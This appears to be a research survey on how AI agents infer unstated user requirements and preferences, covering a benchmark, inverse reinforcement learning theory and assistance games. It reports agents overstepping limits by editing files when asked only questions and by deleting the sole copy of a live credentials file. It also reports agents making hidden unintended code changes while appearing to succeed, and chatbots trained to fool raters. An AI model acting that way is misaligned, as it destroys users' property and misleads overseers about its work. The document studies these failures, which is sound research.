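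Liu and colleagues distinguish stated, true and inferred requirements. The owner's stated requirement is a retry. The true requirements are what the task needs to succeed, including charging each order only once. The inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones. An agent that follows instructions literally limits this estimate to what the owner has stated. The researchers call it "outcome alignment" when an agent meets the true requirements even though the owner has stated only some of them.

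The shop's owner certainly prefers not to charge customers twice. But the fact that makes this preference relevant is in the logs, and the owner does not know it, so asking the owner might not help the agent.

Gaps like this are common. Annotators working with Liu and colleagues went through 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements later in those sessions, and the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of these before the user stated them but had no way to infer the rest. Some of the evidence for those inferences, such as errors, appeared only as the work went on, so the agent couldn't have had all of it at the start. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, which can make a requirement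 look more obvious than it was.

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five true requirements that a program can check. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in the rest. Language models built the tasks by removing parts of complete specifications. People then checked that an agent could discover every missing requirement from the project's code and records or by running experiments. By contrast, *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who reveals the missing requirements over time.

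Each model worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** the instruction gave all five requirements.
- **Partial:** the instruction gave only what the owner understood, and the system prompt told the agent to treat the owner's messages as evidence and to investigate the project.
- **Literal:** the agent got the same incomplete instruction, but the system prompt told it to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and infer nothing more.

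In the partial and literal conditions, the agent could submit its work up to four times. After each failure, a simulated owner described one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, without giving the rule behind it. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, up to four submissions | Full, one submission |
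|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

When the instruction was incomplete, the models' success rate on their first submission fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. They could mostly do the work, since they succeeded when the requirements were written down. A submission counts as a success only if it meets every requirement, so the drop is smaller when measured by the share of requirements met. By that measure, Kimi-K3 fell from 92% to 69%.

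When told to treat the instruction as evidence, the frontier models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission than when told to work literally. The literal condition is a weak baseline, though, because its prompt forbids inference. An agent with an ordinary prompt would probably score somewhere between the two.

Research tasks were harder than software tasks, and incomplete instructions hurt performance more on them. Running the code often reveals that an agent has broken an unstated software requirement. A research requirement might concern which controls an experiment needs, and nothing crashes if the agent leaves one out, so the agent has to notice the requirement in the records.

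Making the agent plan first didn't solve the problem. In the researchers' plan mode, the agent could read files, run experiments and ask the owner questions, but it couldn't edit anything until it had written a plan. The success rate fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Agents often stopped exploring too early, then followed a plan that covered only part of the task. No person reviewed the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether human review would have caught the omissions.

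Most of the improvement after the first submission came from the owner's complaints. No frontier model met more than 18% of its remaining unstated requirements before the owner reported a symptom. After a report, models met between 37% and 59% of the requirements concerned in the next submission, but they often fixed only the reported case. In one task, the owner reported that a response had ended without returning its connection to a shared pool. The underlying rule also covered responses that failed or that the calling program abandoned halfway.

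Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition, including some by four small models that are not in the table. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence about the true requirements:

| What the agent did | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Made up its own rule in place of one the project documented | 25 |
| Ran a test that revealed the violation, and didn't fix it | 21 |
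| Fixed the reported symptom and missed the rule behind it | 11 |
| Built what the owner wrongly believed, despite contrary records | 10 |
| Never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |

In another 4 attempts, a repair broke something that had worked. In the remaining 24, the agent stopped functioning, for example by repeating the same call, and 14 of those came from the small models. Only 10 of the 100 failures came from deferring too much to the owner's words. Agents more often preferred their own idea to the project's documented rule, and a prompt that encourages inference might make that worse.

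In one task, an owner wants a nightly check on the settings of a group of services, but the instruction states only one of the five requirements. Kimi-K3 met three on its first attempt, having found two in the project's records. GPT-5.6-Luna at first met only the stated one, but it learned from each complaint and met all five by its fourth submission. GPT-5.6-Sol never met more than two, and it twice resubmitted unchanged work. When Luna followed the instruction literally, it failed even the stated requirement, because the full rule for it was in the project's files.

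The benchmark is easier than real work in one way, because its builders made sure the evidence for each requirement pointed to a single right answer. Its score is the share of requirements met, with no separate deduction for unwanted changes, so an agent could score well while doing far more than the user wanted.

### Doing more than the user asked

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether agents treat questions as orders. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had a language model continue it as a user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated user asked Kimi K3 why it had handled errors in a particular way. The model agreed with the implied criticism and edited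 three files, including a change the user had never mentioned.

The counts include edits to comments and notes, which a human checker was inclined to allow. The agents' inference also had some basis, since someone who asks why a program is slow often wants it to be faster. But the user may have wanted to understand the problem first, or to fix it another way.

Two models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra, appear in both studies. Kimi K3 succeeded on 22% of TiGanEval's incomplete instructions, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and it responded to questions with edits about five times as often. A single tendency to go beyond the user's words could explain both results, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

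Overreach does more harm when the agent destroys something. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth, named ".env.old", looks like junk but is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four coding products tested deleted it.

Qu and colleagues also tested how much agents rely on explicit limits. Claude Code did not overstep in any run when the prompt stated what the user had consented to. When the researchers removed only that statement, so that the agent had to infer the limits, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs.

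Across about 7,500 runs, the software around the model affected how often the agent overstepped more than the model itself did. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs.

Ordinary tests of success can miss unintended changes to code. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents made such changes in up to 59% of cases while still appearing to complete their tasks.

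### What an inference can justify

The agent that prevents double charges and the agent that deletes the credentials both go beyond the user's words. One way to tell them apart is by the kind of action each takes. In *MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones, the user's request determines which operations the agent may perform, and the surroundings can supply missing details. An agent adding an event to a calendar may take the address from a booking confirmation. It may not follow an instruction in that confirmation to forward the user's itinerary to an outside address, because the user never authorised that disclosure. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) has a similar rule for agents that use websites. Page content can settle what the user's words refer to, but permission has to come from the user's own instruction.

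By this rule, charging each order once is a detail of the retry the shop's owner asked for. Refunding earlier customers whose payments went through but whose orders failed would be a new operation. The agent should report what it found in the logs and leave the refunds to the owner, even if the owner is very likely to approve them.

The rule doesn't catch everything, because deleting files was exactly what the user wanted in the tidying test. The agent also has to have good enough evidence about which files to delete. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, offer a standard for this. An instruction takes certain things for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", for example, assumes that only one reservation fits. For each such assumption, the agent must do one of the following:

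- see evidence that the assumption holds
- get the user's answer
- tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone

Zhao and colleagues point to a similar principle in American agency law, which covers people who act for others. An agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

The standard forbids the agent from deleting the credentials file without asking first, because nothing in the folder shows that the file is unwanted and the agent couldn't recover it once deleted. The standard allows the single-charge retry because the logs show what happens when a payment times out.

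Many agents fall short of this standard. Zhao and colleagues gave 36 earlier agents tasks like the Silva cancellation. The agents acted in 80% of runs when there was one matching record, in 54% when the search displayed one record but reported a total of two, and in 20% when it listed both. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always looked up the second record and never went ahead. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs, so even careful agents need tools that show when the evidence is incomplete.

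Making actions reversible doesn't guarantee that agents will disclose their doubts. The researchers gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo their actions. Of the 12 that acted when the search reported a second record, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

Under the standard, the flight the agent may buy is not necessarily the one that would serve the user best. "Buy the cheapest" gives the agent permission to buy A. Buying B depends on the assumption that the user minds layovers, which past bookings can make likely but not certain, and the ticket is non-refundable. The agent therefore shouldn't buy B without asking, even if those bookings have raised its belief in that assumption to 0.88. At that belief, though, buying A as instructed has an expected regret of $167.

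## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what people prefer

After seeing the user buy two quick connections, the agent put the chance that they mind layovers at 0.88. That figure depends on the exponential choice formula, which assumes that people usually pick what is better for them. The agent held this assumption before it saw the purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the agent could not have learned it from any amount of observed behaviour.

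They split the cause of a person's behaviour into two parts. One is the reward function. The other is the planner, their name for whatever turns what a person wants into what the person does, including biases, habits and slips. A human model is an assumption about the planner. The argument runs as follows:

1. What a person does results from their reward function and their planner together.
2. An agent can observe only what the person does.
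3. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour.
4. Every such pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so further observation cannot rule any of them out.
5. Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the right pair either.
6. An agent therefore needs some assumption about people that does not come from watching them.

The third step can be proved in one line, although it sounds the least likely. For any reward function, there is a possible planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. Inferring both the planner and the reward function from behaviour is like trying to identify two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. They could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

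### Three explanations of one purchase

The user once paid $700 for a flight with a 2-hour layover when a flight with a 12-hour layover cost $600. The table gives three explanations.

| How the user chooses | What the user wants | Reward of quick flight | Reward of slow flight | Flight bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | Low fares and short layovers | −740 | −840 | Quick |
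| Takes the lowest reward | High fares and long layovers | +740 | +840 | Quick |
| Buys the quick flight regardless | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Quick |

The second user wants an expensive ticket and a night in an airport, but always chooses the opposite of what they want. This explanation is absurd, but it fits every purchase that the first one fits.

The explanations differ on what the agent should do next. The first user is $190 better off with fare B than with fare A, the second is $190 better off with A, and the third does not care. An agent could predict all of the user's purchases and still not know which ticket to buy.

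A reversed reward can be plausible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice stays in with a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he has them. These aims are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same move because each comes with a different belief about Bob's cards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty behaviour leaves about an agent's model of the world as well as its rewards.

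### More data and simpler explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, all the pairs fit the person's behaviour.

The earlier calculation depends heavily on the assumed planner. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to follow the exponential formula or its mirror image, which favours the worse option by the same odds. A layover-averse user would then buy the quick flight with probability 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.50, and so would a price-only user. The purchase would therefore leave the agent's belief that the user dislikes layovers at 0.50, as would ten more like it. People would not give the mirror image even odds, because they already know something about how other people choose.

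When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure.

If a program contains a planner and a reward function that together fit a person's behaviour, it can compute that behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn the behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. The explanation that the person wants nothing is therefore never much longer than the right one. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds little length, since it takes only two minus signs.

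Another short explanation of a person's behaviour is that everything they did has a reward of one and everything else has a reward of zero. This would mean that people never make mistakes, so a user who clicked on the wrong fare would be treated as having wanted it.

The right explanation of a person's behaviour needs a lot of detail, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's behaviour would need to include the size of the effect for each good.

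The principle also fails under other measures of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the "wants nothing" explanation is still among the simplest when a program's running time counts towards its complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the explanations above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other pairs, just as silly, would meet that requirement.

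### The proof and the conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove three things:

- Any reward function fits any behaviour, given the right planner.
- The "wants nothing" and "wanted exactly what they did" explanations are close to the simplest that fit.
- Reversing any pair that fits gives another that fits and is about as simple.

The second and third results depend on using a reasonable programming language, one in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Someone could design a language in which the right answer could be written as a single character, and there is no agreed way to rule such languages out.

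They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. This must remain a conjecture until "reasonable" has a formal definition, and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. As evidence, they cite the detail needed to describe biases, people's disagreements about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

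The overall conclusion does not depend much on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable explanation were among the simplest, its reversal would be about as simple, so the agent still could not use simplicity to decide whether to buy A or B.

This ambiguity could lead an agent to act very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's regret at least half of the worst possible. The result does not show how likely the agent is to do this badly, and it does not apply once the agent can assume something about how people choose.

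### If the agent knows how the user chooses

Even when the agent knows the planner exactly, several reward functions can still fit a person's behaviour, though they have far more in common than when the planner is unknown. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this older and milder problem partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, they worked out which reward functions remain possible given several kinds of evidence.

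If someone follows the exponential formula, two kinds of change to the reward function don't affect their behaviour. One is moving reward from one moment to another. If landing in Singapore were worth $100 more to the user and taking off again were worth $100 less, they would book the same flights, as long as they gave both moments equal weight.

The other kind moves reward between outcomes when the user cannot control which one occurs. Suppose every connection the user has booked had a 10% chance of failing. One user might lose $900 when a connection fails and nothing otherwise. Another might dislike every connection as much as losing $90, whether or not it fails. Both value a connection at −$90 on average, so they make the same bookings.

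While the chance of failure stays at 10%, the agent does not need to know which user it has. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity is mostly harmless if the agent acts in the same environment it learned from. But if winter storms raise the chance of failure to 50%, a connection costs the first user $450 on average and still costs the second only $90. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward functions that fit the old evidence can give any value to an action whose odds have changed.

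*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly shows that the reward function remains ambiguous however much data the agent has from one environment. Data from a different environment can resolve some of this ambiguity. For example, bookings from a stormy winter would distinguish the $900 user from the $90 one. But no booking in any season could distinguish a layover-averse user from their exact reversal.

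### If the human model is slightly wrong

A real agent's model of how people choose will be only roughly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models tolerate. The assumption that people always choose what is best tolerates no errors. An agent that uses the exponential formula, however, can still learn which course of action is best for a person, whatever form their mistakes take, provided that in every situation they choose the best option more often than any other. This condition holds for a user who sometimes misclicks, but not for one who usually books flights with long layovers and regrets it most of the time.

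The formula can also work when beta, the number that measures how reliably people choose, is wrong. Suppose the user picks the quick $700 flight over the slow $600 one 73% of the time. A beta of 0.01 implies that the quick flight is $100 better for them, so avoiding an hour of layover is worth $20. A beta of 0.02 implies that it is $50 better, so avoiding an hour is worth $15. With enough choices across many fares and layovers, however, the agent can estimate the weight the user gives to both money and time. A wrong beta then scales both weights by the same factor, so the trade-off between them is still correct.

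Mistakes about how people value the future do more damage. The standard way to model impatience is to multiply a reward by a discount factor, such as 0.9, for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that if the agent's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the reward function it learns can be almost unrelated to the true one.

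Suppose a traveller does not care about stopovers and has a discount factor of 0.91, but the agent assumes 0.90. The agent might consider a reward function that gives the traveller $90,000 for arriving at a stopover and takes away $100,000 one step later, when they leave. At 0.90, the loss counts as $90,000 and cancels the gain, so the function fits someone who does not care about stopovers. At 0.91, the loss counts as $91,000, so an agent that learned this function and then planned with the right discount factor would pay up to $1,000 to avoid a stopover that the traveller doesn't mind.

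The main weakness of the result is that no real traveller has such preferences. It describes the worst case, so one strange counterexample is enough to prove it. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the agent to plausible reward functions might avoid some of the problem, if the true one is among them.

Larger errors can mislead an agent even when the user's preferences are ordinary. Suppose the user would pay $20 during a layover to escape each hour of it, but gives that discomfort only 40% of its weight when booking weeks ahead. The 17 extra hours on fare A then count as $136 instead of $340, so the user takes A to save $150. An agent that assumes the user gave the discomfort its full weight will conclude that they value avoiding an hour of layover at less than about $8.80.

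The agent may get no sign that its model of a person's behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method with the wrong model still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

### Enjoyment or compulsion

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares compulsive users of a social media feed, who make the same mistake again and again, to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

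In their model, the user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and looks at posts one at a time. With probability p, a post hooks the impulsive side and the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each post it is still interested with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v on average, and the time spent on any post would be worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective side has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive side. For a user who visits, the averages are:

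posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wanted to see and the second covers the rest. The table uses invented numbers to compare two users, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| User | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Posts viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the feed (q = 0.90, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
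| Partly compulsive (q = 0.83, p = 0.80) | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

A platform that records only the length of a visit cannot tell these users apart. If it shows the second user more compulsive posts, so that p rises to 0.85, they view almost 12 posts a visit but the net value falls to about 0.2. Visit length keeps rising until p passes about 0.855, when visiting is no longer worthwhile and the user quits altogether.

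The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but goes wrong by assuming that people do what they want. An AI agent with access to someone's phone could make the same mistake. If they asked it to find something to fill a 20-hour layover, it might download hours of short videos because they watch such videos every night.

The agent could not fix this by treating every long session as compulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a post can appeal to both a person's impulses and their considered preferences, and that a host is right to refill the salad when guests finish it.

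A user's behaviour outside the session can be more revealing. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so someone who keeps coming back expects the visits to be worthwhile overall, while someone who deletes it does not. But an agent that gives more weight to the deletion than to the scrolling assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues make this assumption openly. Most people would probably agree with them, but behaviour alone cannot show whether they are right.

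### Where an agent could get its assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An agent needs such assumptions too, and could get them from several sources.

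Psychology is an obvious source of better models of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models that allow for a strong preference for immediate rewards or for attitudes to risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that a wrong human model can cause large errors but found that the errors shrank as the model improved. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Still, no model will capture every bias, and Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the human model from data.

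Simply assuming that people choose rationally is sometimes good enough for learning their preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. People who drive the same roads every week can learn from a bad route, so their choices probably follow their preferences fairly closely. Someone who flies from Melbourne to Washington once every few years gets much less practice, so their choices are probably a less reliable guide to what they prefer.

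Psychologists can also show that people weigh a layover differently when booking a flight than when sitting in the airport. Calling one of those judgments mistaken requires a further assumption, which may be very reasonable.

Watching people in several environments helps once the agent has a decent idea of how they choose. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) describes a learner that infers another agent's reward by putting it in different situations and assuming it responds almost optimally. A booking agent could do something similar by shuffling its search results. If the user picks the top fare whatever it is, they are probably clicking on the first result out of habit. This test works because the agent is comparing two sensible explanations, but it would not rule out a user who always picks the option they like least.

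The user can also tell the agent about their mistakes. A statement like "I always book the long layover and regret it" gives direct evidence about the planner that purchases alone don't provide. The agent has to assume the user is sincere and knows themselves well, but that is often safer than assuming every purchase was wise.

However, people don't fully know themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that the order of questions can change how they describe their values. In one experiment on choices under risk, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after the researchers argued for one of them. An agent should therefore give less weight to one angry message from an airport bench than to a complaint the user has made for years.

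Language models may be the most practical source of these assumptions. They are trained on a vast amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and regret what they do, so they have probably picked up many that people share. Designers would then not have to write them all down, which could make the theorem matter much less in practice. The theorem would still hold, because the assumptions come from other people's writing and not from the user's behaviour.

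Accurate predictions would not show that a language model had the right assumptions. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the agent that predicted most of people's later choices could have done so without identifying which choices were mistakes. A better test would compare a model's judgments about people's mistakes with those people's own judgments after careful thought.

The assumptions also vary between people and between models. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 differed when written instructions conflicted with past choices.

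## Assistance games, in which only the user knows the goal

An agent that learns from past bookings only observes its user. But a user who knows that an agent is helping can also explain, correct and give hints, and the agent can act in ways that invite this. An assistance game models this interaction mathematically. The user and the agent share one reward function, but only the user knows what it is.

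Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work builds on. For the flight, its parts are:

- a set of states s, which record the fares on offer, what the user and agent have said, and whether the agent has bought a ticket
- a set of actions h for the user, such as typing an instruction or answering a question
- a set of actions a for the agent, such as searching, asking, paying or doing nothing
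- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a hidden parameter θ, which describes what the user wants (here, $0 or $20 for each hour of layover avoided)
- a shared reward function R(s, h, a; θ)
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ for later rewards

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The user's policy can depend on θ, while the agent's can depend only on what it has seen. Any pair of policies has a joint expected return:

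J(user's policy, agent's policy) = E[ Σ γ^t × R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ) ]

Here Σ sums the rewards over all time steps t, and E averages over everything uncertain, including θ. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest J.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model in which an agent helps someone whose goal it can't see. In one application, a person clicks through folders to find a file, and the agent offers shortcuts to the folder they seem to be heading for. The person in this model behaves in a fixed way, as part of the agent's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can adapt to the agent and so has a reason to teach it.

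Assistance games are also meant to avoid a flaw in plain inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone in the morning could learn that they want coffee, then try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the agent always aims to get the user what the user wants, and learning about coffee only changes how it does that.

### Asking, watching and waiting

The agent asks a question when doing so raises the joint return, though nothing in J rewards asking itself. At even odds, the agent's best guess, fare B, has an expected regret of $75. If one question would resolve the uncertainty and answering it takes $5 worth of the user's time, asking first is $70 better than guessing.

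Watching the user can be useful for the same reason. If the user is about to look through the fares anyway, the agent may learn as much from which ones they open as from their answer to a question, without interrupting them.

Waiting makes sense when the agent expects to know more later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies assistance games in which the agent will learn the true reward function after some time. The best policy balances the reward the agent expects now against its ability to serve the true reward function once it learns it. Suppose an airline will hold both fares overnight for $10, and the user will answer in the morning. The hold costs much less than the expected regret of buying B at midnight, so the agent should pay for it.

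*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared two ways for an agent to act when it is unsure of the user's goal, using a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One agent picked a goal at random, favoring goals it thought more likely, and pursued it. The other took the action with the best expected result across all the goals. When the quickest route to the likeliest goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, the second agent kept both reachable. But it failed on a problem where it inferred the wrong goal, while the agent that picked at random sometimes helped.

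An agent that is wrongly sure of what the user wants has little reason to ask or wait. If it put the chance that the user minds layovers at 0.99, buying B would have an expected regret of $1.50, so a question that costs $5 would not seem worth asking.

### What changes when approval is not the target

The usual way to train chatbots on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out that this training rewards an assistant for fooling the people who judge it. It also discourages clarifying questions, because the aim is a single reply that people rate highly.

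In an assistance game, the agent's return depends on the user's goal, θ, regardless of what the user says about the agent. One of Liang and colleagues' chatbots earned good ratings by making false claims about products. In an assistance game, those claims would lower its return, because customers would end up with the wrong product.

This advantage depends on being able to measure the true reward during training. If a judge decides whether the user got what they wanted, and the agent can fool the judge, the agent again has an incentive to deceive.

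The reward also has to count what both players do. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an agent only for its own actions, which gave a clearer training signal. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the agent might gain by doing the work itself and stopping the user from acting. The off-switch game, a related model of when an agent would let a person stop it, also relies on the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants.

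### Users who act in order to teach

A user who knows that an agent is learning from them may get a better result by performing the task slightly worse. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a user wants paperclips and staples, and a robot doesn't know how much she values each. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose Alice values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that expects her to work that way would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them. If she makes one of each, the robot would conclude that she values them about equally.

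| Alice makes | Reward from her items | Robot makes | Reward from robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Alice gives up 0.02 on her own work to gain 4.10 from the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulation where a user steers a robot around a grid and the robot then acts by itself. A user who just did the task went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When the user was trying to teach the robot, they visited the other good areas too. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot performed significantly better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned most when it expected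 the user to be fairly reliable but not perfect.

The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that teaching helps but not that people would do it. The best pair of policies also relies on both players having agreed how to play before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how a person and a robot would reach that agreement.

### When the user has no move that works

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how badly an agent can do if it assumes that the user is not thinking about the agent. In their example, a user and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot knows that the user wants one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The user will place the third and the robot the fourth.

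The user wants a shape that needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other possible shape, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. A correctly placed block earns one point, and a misplaced one loses a point.

Suppose the robot's belief in the user's true goal starts at b, and the user puts a block at the side. Someone working alone towards the true shape would always do this. Someone building the L could start with either block, so they would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is:

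b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.25, the belief rises only to 0.40. The robot still thinks the L is more likely, so it completes it by putting its block on top. If the user puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the user wants the L and puts its block at the side, which also completes the L. Whenever b is below 1/3, the user has no move that prevents the wrong structure. Assuming a more rational user doesn't help, since the formula already assumes that the user never makes a mistake.

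The repair is for the robot to assume that the user anticipates how it will react. Lazarski and Fisac build this up in steps:

1. Imagine a user who works as if alone.
2. Imagine a simple robot that expects such a user and usually, but not always, makes the move it thinks best.
3. Imagine a user who chooses each move by predicting how the simple robot will respond.
4. Have the real robot interpret the user's move as coming from the user in step 3.

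The table gives the expected joint score for each of the user's moves when b = 0.25 and the simple robot's beta is 1 per point.

| User's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| True shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A user who wants the L does better by putting a block on top, because that move is enough for the simple robot to choose the right action. Only a user who wants the true shape would put a block at the side. So when the real robot sees a block put there, the probability it assigns to the true shape rises to 1 from any starting value above zero.

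That certainty comes from assuming that the user in step 3 always picks the better move. If that user had a beta of 5 per point, the belief would reach about 0.86. With a beta of 1, it would reach only 0.40, no better than before.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in action-separable games. In these games, every goal has at least one move that signals it and no other goal, and the user doesn't have to give up any reward to signal. The paperclip game fails the second condition because Alice gives up 0.02 to send her signal. Games with more goals than moves fail the first. When both conditions hold, a computer can find the best policies about as quickly as if the robot knew the goal.

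Real users may not choose their moves to signal their goal. Suppose a quarter of users want the true shape, the rest want the L, and all of them work as if alone. The simple robot builds the right structure for everyone who wants the L, or 75% of users. The robot that treats moves as signals builds the right structure for everyone who wants the true shape but only half of those who want the L, because the other half put a block at the side without intending a signal. In total, it builds the right structure for 62.5% of users.

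Lazarski and Fisac answer that their robot leaves the user more control. A user who wanted the L and got the other shape can put the block on top next time, while a user with the simple robot can do nothing. This argument is good for tasks that people repeat, but weaker for buying a non-refundable ticket, where the user learns the code by paying for a mistake.

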